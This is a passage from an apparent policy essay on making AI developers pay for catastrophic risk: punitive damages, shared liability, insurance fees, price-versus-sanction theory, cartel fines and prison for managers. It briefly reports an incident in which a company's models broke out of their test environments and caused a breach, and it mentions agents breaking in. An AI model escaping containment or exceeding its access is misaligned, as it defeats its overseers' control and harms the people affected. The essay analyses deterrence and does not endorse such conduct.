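Existing law would help a plaintiff in some respects. Lotz notes that a California statute prevents a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and a plaintiff could cite OpenAI's own technical report as evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

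Strict liability would be harder to obtain. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) calls the breach a perfect example of an activity that deserves strict liability, but concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts would impose it under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

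### What a jury would have to estimate

Even with a willing plaintiff, a jury would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been. Delangue, whose company was the victim, said in November that the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe was close to zero. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate for an extinction-level event was 5 percent. Both figures are about AI in general, but the jury would need the probability that one company's test would cause a catastrophe.

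Weil suggests starting from evaluations of the model. For each route to a catastrophe, experts would estimate whether the model could cause harm that way and whether it would. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum for N, because the experts will have missed some. The jury has to judge the risk as a reasonable person with the company's information would have judged it before deployment. An accident can show what the company should have known, but the jury must not assume the company could have foreseen it in detail.

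Weil answers people who think estimating the risk is hopeless by pointing out that every other policy requires the same estimate. A regulator deciding how strict to be has to make it too, usually before anything has gone wrong. The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula, under which damages rise with the number of dangerous features, from a set list, that an accident involved. Weil considers that formula arbitrary.

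Weil also argues that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are right on average, because a company responds to the damages it expects. This argument is weaker when awards approach the company's wealth. Suppose the right award is $800 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $1.6 trillion. The average is right, but a company with $1 trillion pays either nothing or $1 trillion, so it expects to pay only $500 billion. The experiments on erratic jury awards described earlier are therefore a bigger problem for Weil's plan than he acknowledges.

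The law on punitive damages is an even larger obstacle. If courts limited them to nine times compensation, the $10 million of injuries in the clinical trial would allow at most $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion charge. Weil thinks courts have the power to change the rules but probably won't, so he puts more hope in legislation. He admitted to AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, though he thinks they might if they were already considering a ban on the most capable models.

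He also found a gap in wrongful death law, which in nearly every state awards no damages for what the dead person lost. Taken literally, the law would set damages for painless human extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive to suffer a loss.

### Making rivals pay

Another way to recover more than one company can pay is to collect from several. Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible company can pay, the other frontier companies should cover the rest. Riskier companies would owe larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already run a similar system for insurers. When one fails, its competitors pay its claims.

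Suppose five companies have $1 trillion each, and one of them takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of a million deaths. Making all five liable raises the expected payment from $1 billion to $5 billion, since together they can pay $5 trillion. But the company taking the risk still expects to lose only $1 billion, because its rivals would pay the rest. Its incentive to avoid the risk improves only if those rivals can influence what it does.

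Friedman thinks AI companies would cooperate to reduce the risk. They could agree on safety practices and audits, share tools for controlling models, or form a joint insurance fund that charges riskier members more. Congress could exempt these agreements from antitrust law. But a company ahead in the race might refuse to sign, and each of its rivals would prefer that the others pay to monitor it.

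Friedman would normally make the responsible company pay everything it has before its rivals pay anything, so that companies don't rely on each other's money. He would consider exceptions, such as for a company close to a safety breakthrough.

The victims could not count on $5 trillion either. A catastrophe caused by one AI company would cut the value of all of them, so its rivals would have the least money when they had to pay. Even the full $5 trillion would cover about a third of the harm.

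### The state as insurer of last resort

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues for collecting the money before the model exists. Trout objects that Weil's damages would give companies a weak and inconsistent signal, and that a company might consider it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety research. Under his plan, any developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, and the government would cover the damages from a disaster.

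For a one-in-a-thousand risk of a million deaths, the fee would be $14.2 billion. Because every developer pays it, p, the probability of having to pay, is close to one, and the plan doesn't depend on near misses or on victims willing to sue.

The government has to set the fee, but developers know more about their models than it does. Trout would survey independent experts and the developers themselves, and score their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. An estimate earns more when it is more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents then earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

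A developer would still want to understate the risk to lower its fee. Trout would therefore make most respondents independent, and could leave out a developer's own answers when calculating what it owes. Leaving them out could give developers a reason to exaggerate the danger of their rivals' models, though large rewards for honest answers might outweigh that incentive. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

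The fee also has to reflect the risk each developer creates. Trout criticizes the American nuclear program for charging by a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to take care once they had chosen its size. His own fee, which would rise with the computing power used in training, would have the same flaw unless the experts also considered each developer's safeguards. Weil similarly objects to a tax on AI risk because two models of the same size can be very unequally dangerous, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

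Part of the revenue would match what developers spend on safety research, with more public money for projects that many of them support. Under the standard formula for this kind of matching, a project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no public money, while one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets $12 million.

In the nuclear program, the government covers the largest risks without charging for them. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Under the same arrangement for AI, insurers and AI companies would together pay less than 0.1 percent of the cost of a million deaths. Weil opposes copying the arrangement for AI because regulators know how to make a reactor safe,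 but nobody yet knows how to do that for highly capable models.

A government might have to help after a disaster whether or not it had promised to. In his later paper, Trout warns that AI companies may take less care because they expect a rescue. He thinks this is plausible if they become critical to the economy or national security. The fee would make them pay for that expected help in advance.

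The government could not cover every loss, and Trout notes that governments, like companies, are judgment-proof against extinction. The fee can still deter developers because they pay it before any catastrophe. It can also stop a dangerous model from being trained, which a later fine cannot do. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction, the fee would be $114 trillion. No company could pay that, so none would be allowed to start training the model.

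## Prices, sanctions and harms that money cannot repair

A fee of $114 trillion would in effect prohibit the training run, but the fee depends on an estimate of the run's chance of causing extinction. If a company persuaded the government that this chance was one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the fee would fall to $114 billion, and a rich company might pay it. The government could instead forbid the training run and punish any company that went ahead.

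*Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the Berkeley law professor Robert Cooter, defines a price as money the state charges for doing what it permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids.

### Charging for an act or forbidding it

Legal scholars have traditionally thought of law as commands backed by threats, while economists tend to see it as a list of official prices for harming other people. According to the policy magazine *Regulation*'s 1985 summary of his article, Cooter thought legal scholars overlooked how badly officials run an economy by giving orders, and economists overlooked that some misbehavior should not be for sale.

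Under a price, the total owed rises smoothly with the amount of the activity, so a factory that pays $100 for each gallon of waste it dumps pays another $100 for one more gallon. A sanction jumps at a legal limit, so a driver whose blood alcohol is slightly below the limit owes nothing, while one slightly above it faces the full penalty.

Because of this jump, Cooter argued, most people are far from the point where breaking the law would benefit them. Moderate changes in the penalty's size or frequency therefore have little effect on what they do, but they do respond if the state changes what the law allows. Under a price, many more people are close to indifferent, so a small change in the price changes their behavior.

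Suppose a company can test a model in up to five stages, each costing $100 million. The first stage reduces expected harm by $500 million, and the next four by $300 million, $150 million, $80 million and $40 million. The company should stop after three. The state can charge the company for the expected harm that remains, or require a number of stages and impose an expected penalty of $1 billion for doing fewer.

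| Officials' mistake | Stages under a price | Cost of the mistake | Stages under a sanction | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | $0 | 3 | $0 |
| They set the payment at half the right level | 2 | $50m | 3 | $0 |
| They set the payment at twice the right level | 4 | $20m | 3 | $0 |
| They think one stage is best | 3 | $0 | 1 | $250m |
| They think five stages are best | 3 | $0 | 5 | $80m |

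Cooter's rule of thumb follows from this pattern. Officials should use a price if they can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best, and a sanction if they know what people ought to do but cannot measure the harm.

The pattern depends on a penalty large enough to create the jump. Companies in the studies described earlier did respond to extra inspections and fines, which suggests that ordinary regulatory penalties are often too small to create one.

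A law's label doesn't always show whether it imposes a price or a sanction. Cooter classed strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction, and he suggested telling the two apart by what the payment depends on. A price varies with the harm, whatever the offender's state of mind, while a sanction usually varies with the offender's state of mind and need not vary with the harm. Cooter (1998) explains in *Models of Morality in Law and Economics* that a wrong becomes more serious as it goes from accidental to reckless to intentional, because the wrongdoer shows more disrespect for society's judgment. By this test, Weil's punitive damages are mostly a price, since they rise with the expected harm. The European Union's fines for breaking its AI rules are closer to sanctions.

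### Setting the penalty by the gain

A price has to equal the harm, because its purpose is to make the offender compare the harm with his gain. A sanction is meant to stop him altogether, so it only has to exceed his gain. If the state catches him with probability p, a sanction deters when

f > g/p.

This condition does not depend on the size of the harm. Suppose a company can save $2 billion by skipping a safeguard, and skipping it adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of a million deaths. If those deaths occurred, the harm would be $14.2 trillion. The table shows the penalties the state would need if the company had a 50% chance of escaping them.

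| What the state punishes | Penalty based on the harm | Penalty based on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping the safeguard | $28.4bn | More than $4bn |
| The catastrophe itself | $28.4tn | More than $4tn |

A company with $1 trillion could pay either penalty in the first row but neither in the second. The $4 billion sanction therefore works only if the state imposes it for skipping the safeguard. If the state waits for the catastrophe, the company divides the penalty by a thousand before comparing it with the $2 billion, so even a sanction based on the gain would have to be too large to collect.

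Punishing the omission can also deter the company when detection is poor. The company has $1 trillion to lose, so a large enough fine can deter it as long as the probability of detection, p, is above 0.2 percent. If the state could collect only the $237 billion that Anthropic had after its share sales, p would have to be above about 0.8 percent.

The state still has to estimate the gain, which may be much larger than the cost of the safeguard. If skipping the safeguard let a company release a model months before its rivals, the gain might be $50 billion. The company would then treat a $4 billion fine as a price worth paying. To be safe, the state could threaten a fine of more than $100 billion. That would be far too high as a price, but as a sanction it costs nothing if every company obeys and courts never punish one by mistake.

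But courts make mistakes. Posner gives the example of a death penalty for carelessly injuring someone with a car. People would drive too slowly or give up driving, because even a careful driver might have an accident or face a wrongful conviction. Similarly, a company with a 1 percent chance of wrongly paying a $100 billion fine has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it might abandon a safe and useful model that would have earned less than that.

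### Deaths that nobody can pay for

A penalty based on the offender's gain can be set without deciding what a life is worth. Becker had to consider that question because he wanted fines to cover the harm. He accepted that some crimes, such as murder and rape, are so heinous that no amount of money could make up for them. But he considered this a special case of harm that exceeds the offender's resources, so he again proposed adding prison or some other punishment to the fine.

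A company with $10 billion that did $20 billion of damage could compensate everyone it harmed if it had twice as much money, but no amount of wealth would let a killer compensate the person he killed. Posner points out that no finite sum would persuade an ordinary person to give up his life on the spot, because he could not enjoy the money.

Becker's argument still holds for deterrence despite this objection. The state can deter someone from killing for a $100,000 inheritance without putting a price on the victim's life. It only needs an expected penalty worse than losing $100,000. A rich killer can pay that penalty in money, but a poor one may have to go to prison, as Becker said.

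The argument is weaker if the state wants to charge a price. If each death were an infinite harm, any activity that could kill someone would have an infinite expected harm, and nobody could afford to drive. But people accept small risks of death for modest sums, and the value of a statistical life measures this trade-off. They demand disproportionately more as the risk grows, so Posner thinks damages may work well enough for the risks of careless driving but not for the much larger risks that violent criminals impose.

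By this standard, some mass deaths have a price in advance even though nobody could compensate the victims afterward. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, spread evenly over 340 million Americans, gives each person about a one-in-340,000 chance of dying. At the value of a statistical life, each person would want about $42 to accept that risk, for a total of $14.2 billion, the same as the charge for releasing the model.

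A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is harder to price this way. Everyone on Earth would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, so the same calculation gives $14,200 per person. People might well want more for so large a risk. The figure also leaves out the risk to everyone they love and to all future generations.

Becker's remedy also fails for extinction. After a murder, or a disaster that kills a million people, the state can still imprison whoever was responsible. After extinction, there would be no court to fine the company and no guards to hold its managers. The probability of a sanction would be zero, so the expected sanction would be zero too, however long the sentence. Becker's special case therefore covers murder reasonably well but not extinction, which would prevent punishment even if the offender could pay.

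The managers would also die in an extinction, which gives them some reason to be careful. But a manager who cared only about himself and valued his life at $14.2 million would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction for $14,200, ignoring the other eight billion deaths. Any legal penalty that makes him take those deaths into account has to be imposed before the catastrophe.

### Why some acts are not for sale

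Becker described every punishment as a price. Posner argued against letting thieves bypass the market, which leads to a penalty that works more like a sanction than a price.

Suppose a jewel is worth $1,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a thief. If the thief always has to pay for the owner's loss, he pays $1,000 and gains $9,000 overall. This theft increases social welfare as measured so far. Posner would make the thief pay more than his own gain, say $11,000, so that he does better by buying the jewel.

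Posner reasons that a court cannot tell how much the jewel is worth to its owner or the thief. A theft, unlike a sale, doesn't show that the person taking the jewel values it more than the owner does. A court that can observe only the jewel's market value should therefore set the penalty well above that value, in case the thief values the jewel unusually highly.

This argument does not fit AI companies especially well. Posner is concerned with people who take wealth without creating any. He exempts losses from productive acts such as invention, because an inventor could never find and pay everyone who loses from a new product. He would also excuse a lost hiker who avoids starving by eating food from an empty cabin, since the hiker cannot bargain with the owner. A company that wants to release a risky model cannot bargain with eight billion people either. But it can ask a government for permission,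 and a licensing system is probably the nearest substitute for asking everyone.

Posner's second argument, which fits better, is that damages alone cannot deter someone who could never pay them. The state therefore has to use punishments such as prison, spend more on catching offenders, or punish dangerous preparations before anyone gets hurt. His example of a preparation is an attempted murder that injures nobody. A company that skips a required safeguard can likewise deserve punishment even if no harm follows, although it does not intend any.

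### When a fine works like a price

People may treat a fine as the price of doing something the state means to forbid. The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late.

Research assistants counted late parents for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centers then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. They added the fines to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels, and dropped the fine after twelve weeks. The other four centers never introduced a fine.

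| Period | Late arrivals per week, average center with the fine | Late arrivals per week, average center without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals fell slightly in the first week of the fine, from 7.8 per center to 6.5, but rose to 17.2 by the fourth week. They did not come down after the centers dropped the fine.

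Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence of being late was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The contract had not specified a penalty for lateness, and parents may have worried that a center would expel their child. The gradual rise in lateness fits this explanation, since parents seem to have tested how far they could go.

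The other explanation is that the fine made late parents feel they were buying a service, where before they had felt they were imposing on a generous teacher. On this view, they still saw the teacher's time as a commodity after the fine was removed, but one with a price of zero.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the fine reassured parents that nothing worse would happen, the centers should have kept the threat of expulsion alongside it. A regulator could likewise warn that a company that keeps paying fines will lose its license. If the fine removed parents' guilt, the threat might not restore it. The loss of guilt probably matters less for a company that already treats penalties as a business expense, but it could still affect employees who would otherwise object to skipping a safeguard.

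The fine was also small, about what a baby-sitter charged for 30 to 40 minutes. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. In Cooter's terms, the centers announced a sanction but set it below what many parents gained from being late. The AI Kill Switch Act's daily penalty could likewise be less than what a company with Anthropic's revenue would gain by violating the Act.

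The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the study had gone as described because, in his experience, people in Israel rarely enforce rules. In remarks that the economics website Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini responded with a follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). They used ten centers again, recorded each family's lateness, and made it possible for Rubinstein to call the managers. Lateness rose in the six centers with the fine and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before, as you would expect if they had the most to gain from a cheap extra half hour.

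This answers some of Rubinstein's complaints, but the same two researchers ran both studies. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with a survey and got the opposite result. Fines deterred respondents, who went back to their original behavior once the fines ended. The researchers caution that answering a survey is different from acting in real life. The day-care result is therefore a good reason to avoid very small fines, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a company would pay $4 billion to save $2 billion.

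### Where to draw the line

Officials who rely on a large sanction must still decide what to forbid, but in some ways this is easier than setting a price. In the example of the $2 billion safeguard, officials setting a price would need to know whether skipping the safeguard added a risk of one in a hundred or one in a thousand, because the right price would differ by a factor of ten. To forbid skipping it, they need only be confident that the added risk of a million deaths is above about one in 7,100, the threshold above which the expected harm exceeds $2 billion. If the danger is extinction, the threshold is about one in 57 million.

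Officials also have to know that the safeguard works. They can be fairly sure about some precautions, such as keeping a model that is practicing cyberattacks off the internet. They know much less about how much testing makes a highly capable model safe, or whether any amount does. Cooter's rule of thumb helps little there, because they can neither measure the expected harm nor identify the right conduct.

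A large penalty makes a badly set legal standard more expensive. If the state requires a useless $2 billion test and heavily penalizes companies that skip it, every company will pay for the test. Companies will also lobby harder over the standard than over the size of the fine, because the standard determines what they have to do.

Companies that obey the rules may have little reason to reduce risk further. Suppose a required safeguard halves a one-in-a-thousand risk of a million deaths. The remaining expected harm is $7.1 billion, but a company that has installed the safeguard owes no penalty for that harm and can release a model that will earn only $1 billion. The state could also forbid the release or charge the company for the remaining risk, but it would then need to estimate that risk.

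Lawmakers could require "reasonable" safeguards instead of specifying them. Such a rule would go out of date more slowly, and courts could take account of what companies had learned. But a company would not know exactly what the rule required until a court ruled on its case, and the risk of a multibillion-dollar penalty might lead even a careful company to give up worthwhile work.

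## Cartel fines that firms could not pay

Price-fixing is easier to forbid than careless AI development, because a firm that has secretly agreed on prices with its rivals almost certainly knows it has. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to set prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Economists have estimated how much cartels gain and how often the authorities catch them, calculated the fine that would deter them, and compared it with what the member firms own. Some economists see the comparison as a reason to send managers to prison.

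Most economists who had written about penalties for price-fixing had followed Becker and concluded that the state should punish only companies, and only with fines. *Why Price Fixers Should Go to Prison* (Werden and Simon, 1987) challenged this view. Werden and Simon were economists at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which prosecutes cartels.

### From the overcharge to the fine

Werden later restated the calculation with Hammond and Barnett, two senior prosecutors from the Division. *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels* (2011) assumes that a cartel expects to raise prices by 10 percent for six years, which brings in 60 percent of one year's sales of the affected product. The fine comes two years after the cartel ends, and by then the gains have grown to about 80 percent of a year's sales at 6 percent interest. The three conclude that the members' fines must add up to about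 twice a year's sales. To deter, a penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of conviction (g/p), so this figure implies a 40 percent chance of conviction if the whole overcharge is profit.

Few firms could pay that much if they sold only the cartelized product. In 2007, American corporations together had a net worth of $28.8 trillion, about equal to their yearly sales, and held $3.6 trillion in cash. A firm with average finances and $1 billion in sales would therefore have a net worth of about $1 billion and hold about $125 million in cash. If all its sales were in the cartelized market, it would owe $2 billion. If only a tenth were, it would owe $200 million, which it could pay by borrowing or selling assets.

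Werden and colleagues add that a ruinous fine would hurt employees, suppliers and towns that had no part in the cartel. It could also weaken or remove a competitor, even though the law is meant to protect competition.

The 10 percent overcharge comes from the US Sentencing Commission, which adopted it in the 1980s as an estimate of the average gain. Its guidelines start from a fine of 20 percent of affected sales, with 10 percent for the gain and 10 percent for other harm to consumers. For a six-year cartel, the starting fine equals 1.2 years of affected sales before adjustments. According to *Price-fixing Overcharges*, the estimate may have rested largely on an evaluation of only three conspiracies. Cohen and Scheffman objected in 1989 that 10 percent was almost certainly too high for cartels with large sales.

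Later evidence mostly suggests that the Commission's 10 percent figure is too low. Median and average overcharges range from 15 to 36 percent across all available economic studies of cartels and all final verdicts in American cartel cases that reported an overcharge. These figures may exaggerate the typical overcharge, since economists have more reason to study cartels that clearly worked. The American Antitrust Institute (2014), which campaigns for stronger enforcement, asked the Commission to double its figure.

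### The chance of getting caught

The other important number is p. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) estimated that a cartel's chance of being indicted by federal authorities in any given year is at most 13 to 17 percent. They based this on how long cartels lasted in a large sample of Justice Department cases, using a statistical model in which cartels start and end at random.

Cartel durations give only an upper limit on the yearly chance of being caught. In a simplified example, if cartels last seven years on average, about one in seven ends each year. Some end because their members quarrel or a new competitor arrives, so the authorities catch at most one in seven a year.

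The method uses data only on cartels that were caught. If undetected cartels are better hidden, the chance of catching a typical cartel is lower than the estimate. The data also predate the reforms that encouraged cartel members to confess.

Bryant and Eckard's figure is the chance of detection in a given year. Treating it as the chance over a cartel's whole life makes the necessary fine look much larger than it is. VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing?* calculates that a 15 percent detection rate calls for fines of 6.7 times the cartel's expected gains. For a six-year cartel with a 10 percent overcharge, that would be four years' sales. This is correct if 15 percent is the chance that the authorities ever catch the cartel. If it is the chance each year, a fine of two-thirds of a year's sales is enough, because 15 percent of that fine equals the 10 percent of annual sales that the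 members gain by continuing for another year.

The table uses yearly chances and ignores interest. It assumes that the fine does not depend on how long the cartel lasted, that the whole overcharge is profit, and that a firm's net worth equals its yearly sales.

| Overcharge | Yearly chance of getting caught | Fine needed, in years of affected sales | Largest share of a firm's sales that the cartel can cover if the firm is to pay from its net worth |
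|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0.67 | All |
| 10% | 5% | 2 | 50% |
| 25% | 15% | 1.67 | 60% |
| 25% | 5% | 5 | 20% |

The case for prison based on unpayable fines is therefore strong if cartels overcharge by 25 percent and the authorities catch one in twenty each year. It is weaker than it looks if overcharges are modest and Bryant and Eckard's upper limit is close to the actual detection rate. Even in the first row, though, the fine is more than five times the cash of a firm that sells only the cartelized product.

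### What convicted firms could afford

Economists have also examined the accounts of 386 firms convicted of price-fixing between 1955 and 1993. They used seven measures of what each firm could pay, ranging from the funds its current operations brought in to its total equity. A fine equal to total equity would leave a firm technically bankrupt. Most of the firms could pay the fines they received, and in many cases they could also have paid the optimal fine by Becker's standard.

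The first finding is unsurprising, because the maximum corporate fine was $50,000 until 1974 and $1 million until 1990. The second is a real problem for the view that firms generally cannot pay fines large enough to deter them. But the sample may overrepresent larger firms, because their accounts are easier to find, and a firm that sells one product in one region is more likely to go bankrupt than they are.

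Some firms have persuaded the authorities that they could not pay. The memory-chip maker Hynix agreed in 2005 to pay $185 million over five years without interest, after the Justice Department accepted that a larger fine would exceed its ability to pay. American guidelines allow such reductions only as far as necessary to avoid substantially endangering the firm's survival, but some evidence suggests that the Department has granted larger ones. Because the American fine usually comes first, firms in international cartels can also use it to argue to the European Commission that a second fine would bankrupt them.

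Levenstein and Suslow (2010) accept that authorities should consider a firm's ability to pay, since a bankrupt firm cannot compete. But they warn that firms deciding whether to join a cartel will expect reduced fines too. To keep the expected sanction the same, the state has to make up for the reductions in some other way.

### Are European fines high enough?

The European Commission cannot imprison anyone, so it relies almost entirely on fines to punish cartels. Between 2001 and 2012, it fined 479 companies in 73 cartels a total of €18.4 billion, an average of about €38 million per company.

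Combe and Monnier, in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe: The Myth of Overenforcement* (2011), estimated the optimal fine for each of 64 cartel decisions from 1975 to 2009. They found the actual fines moderate overall, whatever probability of detection they assumed. *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases: The Myth of Underdeterrence* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a clear majority of the European Commission's recent fines were large enough to deter. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* reports a similar result, but for "a majority" of fines rather than a clear majority.

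The more favorable estimates take account of how fragile cartels are. Every member is tempted to undercut the others and take their customers. Suppose a firm could earn €50 million by cheating now, or €60 million by staying in the cartel. If a firm that leaves escapes the fine, an expected fine of just over €10 million makes cheating more profitable than staying, and the cartel collapses. A calculation that ignored cheating would put the necessary expected fine at €60 million. But a firm that leaves usually remains liable for what it has already done, so fines may do less to break up existing cartels than this example suggests.

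Neither side observes the cartels that fines prevented. The 73 cartels that the Commission punished show that fines did not deter everybody, but we can infer little from them about how many other firms considered fixing prices and decided against it.

### Prison and leniency in the United States

American law has allowed prison for price-fixing since 1890, but nobody went to prison for it in the first seventy years or so. The first people who did had fixed the prices of hand tools such as shovels and rakes, and received 90 days each. In 1974 Congress made price-fixing a felony and raised the maximum term from one year to three, and in 2004 it raised the maximum to ten. According to Werden and Simon, 40 of the 126 people sentenced in fiscal years 1984 and 1985 went to jail. Courts imposed terms of at least two years on ten people in the 1990s and on twenty between 2000 and 2010.

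Corporate fines grew as well. *Criminal Antitrust Fines and Penalties* (Farber, Litvak and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Justice Department obtained $338 million in criminal antitrust fines and penalties in 2005 and more than $3.6 billion in 2015. An investigation of car-parts makers alone had produced over $2.9 billion from 47 companies by late 2016.

Werden and colleagues think prison deters managers in a way that fines cannot, partly because employers often find a way to pay a manager's fine. They report that a senior executive told a former head of the Division that his company could take care of him if only money was at stake, but could do nothing for him if he faced losing his liberty. Prosecutors have an obvious interest in believing this, but defense lawyers apparently see the same reaction in their clients.

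The threat of prison also helps the authorities find cartels. Since 1993, the first qualifying firm to confess before the Division knows of the cartel has automatically escaped criminal penalties, along with its cooperating employees. A firm that confesses later may still qualify. Individuals have been able to apply on their own since 1994. An earlier leniency program, which didn't guarantee escape from penalties, attracted about one application a year and never uncovered a significant cartel.

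Leniency works by making cartel members afraid that another member will confess first. Suppose a firm faces a $500 million fine if that happens, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of it this year. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of $100 million, so the firm may decide to confess, and the other members know this. A larger penalty can therefore raise p, the probability of punishment, whereas harsher penalties at the Old Bailey lowered it by making juries reluctant to convict.

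More than 90 percent of the Division's cartel fines since 1996 came from investigations that leniency applicants assisted, according to Werden and colleagues. This is good evidence that confessions help prosecutors win cases, but weaker evidence that p is high, because some applicants confess after an investigation has begun and nobody knows how many cartels remain undetected. Cartels are also discovered by accident. After the chemical company Clariant bought a business from Hoechst, it found evidence that Hoechst had been fixing prices and reported it.

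Even with prison and leniency, American penalties may be much too low. Connor and Lande, in *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy*, added up two decades of fines, restitution and private damages, with an allowance for the burden of prison and house arrest. The total was only 9 to 21 percent of what they thought deterrence required, so even at the upper end, penalties would have to rise about fivefold. Their result depends on the same disputed estimates of overcharges and detection rates. Still, federal prosecutions for price-fixing seem to have deterred collusion in the American bread industry.

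Connor and Miller (2018), in *Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines*, studied companies that American courts fined between 1996 and March 2010 for taking part in international cartels. Fines were larger when the economic harm was greater, as the theory recommends. The theory also predicts that fines will vary with the chance of detection, but they did not. Companies that paid larger fines also had managers who served more months in prison. Waldfogel found the opposite for fraud, where the offender pays the fine himself.

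### How far AI companies resemble cartels

Cartel fines become too large to pay mainly because the chance of being caught is low. A cartel's gains are limited by its sales, so an overcharge of 25 percent for six years comes to one and a half years' sales, and many members could pay that if the authorities caught every cartel. A million deaths would cost about 210 years of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter pace, which the company could not pay even if leniency programs and better detectives made detection certain.

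Cartels also have no benefits worth protecting, at least as the Justice Department defines them, so the state loses little by scaring firms away from anything that resembles one, whereas scaring companies away from AI could deprive society of large benefits. Managers who meet in secret to fix prices know they are breaking the law. Those who release a dangerous model may sincerely believe it is safe, and the threat of a long prison sentence cannot make them avoid a danger they have not recognized.

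The cartel figures do not apply to AI catastrophes. Economists can argue about whether cartels overcharge by 10 or 25 percent because they have hundreds of cases to compare, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

The resemblance to cartels is much closer for offences that an AI company commits before any catastrophe, such as hiding a failed safety test or a break-in by its own agents. These offences are secret, deliberate and repeatable, and several employees usually know about them. California has complained that OpenAI did not disclose most of its incidents, and antitrust prosecutors face similar concealment. A state could offer immunity to the first employee who reports such an offence, as American prosecutors do for price-fixers. But a company hiding its own failure has no fellow conspirator that might report it first, so the offer would work only if employees themselves faced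 punishment for staying silent.

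## What prison adds once the money is exhausted

Because a company cannot go to prison, if the threat of taking everything an AI company owns is too weak to deter it, the state can only add to that threat by punishing the people who make the company's decisions. They own far less than the company, but they also gain far less from skipping a safeguard, so a much smaller penalty can outweigh their gain. A court can also take their money before it sends anyone to prison.

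### Fines, clawbacks and forfeited shares

Suppose again that a company with $1 trillion can save $2 billion by skipping a safeguard, and that skipping it adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of a million deaths. The chief executive owns 1 percent of the shares, worth $10 billion, and has another $1 billion in cash, houses and other investments. If the saving makes the company worth $2 billion more, his shares gain $20 million. The manager in charge of the release has $5 million and will get a $2 million bonus if the model comes out on time. Each has a one-in-five chance of conviction if they skip the safeguard.

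A clawback makes a manager return pay she has already received. It cannot deter her by itself, because she keeps the money whenever she escapes. If a clawback takes only her gain, g, with probability p, she still expects to keep

g(1 − p).

For the release manager, that is $1.6 million of her $2 million bonus. A court has to take more than g/p, or $10 million, to deter her, so it must add a personal fine to the clawback.

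Companies often pay managers partly in shares they receive only after several years. A court can cancel those shares at almost no cost, and the manager cannot have hidden them offshore. But a catastrophe would make the shares nearly worthless, so forfeiture works best as a penalty for an offence committed before one happens. American stock exchanges already require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses based on misstated accounts. A similar rule could cover bonuses for releasing a model without its required tests.

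Financial penalties deter a manager only if the company doesn't reimburse her. Antitrust prosecutors found that employers often do, and even if the law forbids reimbursement, a generous raise two years later would be hard to challenge. An employer can't serve a prison sentence for her, which is a reason to threaten prison even before her money runs out.

### Testing Shavell's conditions

Shavell's 1985 article named five things a state should consider before using nonmonetary sanctions such as prison. A fine is less likely to deter someone who has few assets, stands to gain a lot or has a good chance of escaping punishment. When a fine is not enough, prison is more likely to be worth its cost if the act is likely to cause harm and the harm would be large.

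| Condition | Chief executive | Release manager |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $11bn | $5m |
| Gain from skipping the safeguard | $20m | $2m |
| Chance of escaping punishment | 80% | 80% |
| Likelihood of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Size of harm | $14.2tn | $14.2tn |
| Penalty needed to outweigh the gain | More than $100m | More than $10m |
| Can a fine alone deter? | Yes | No |

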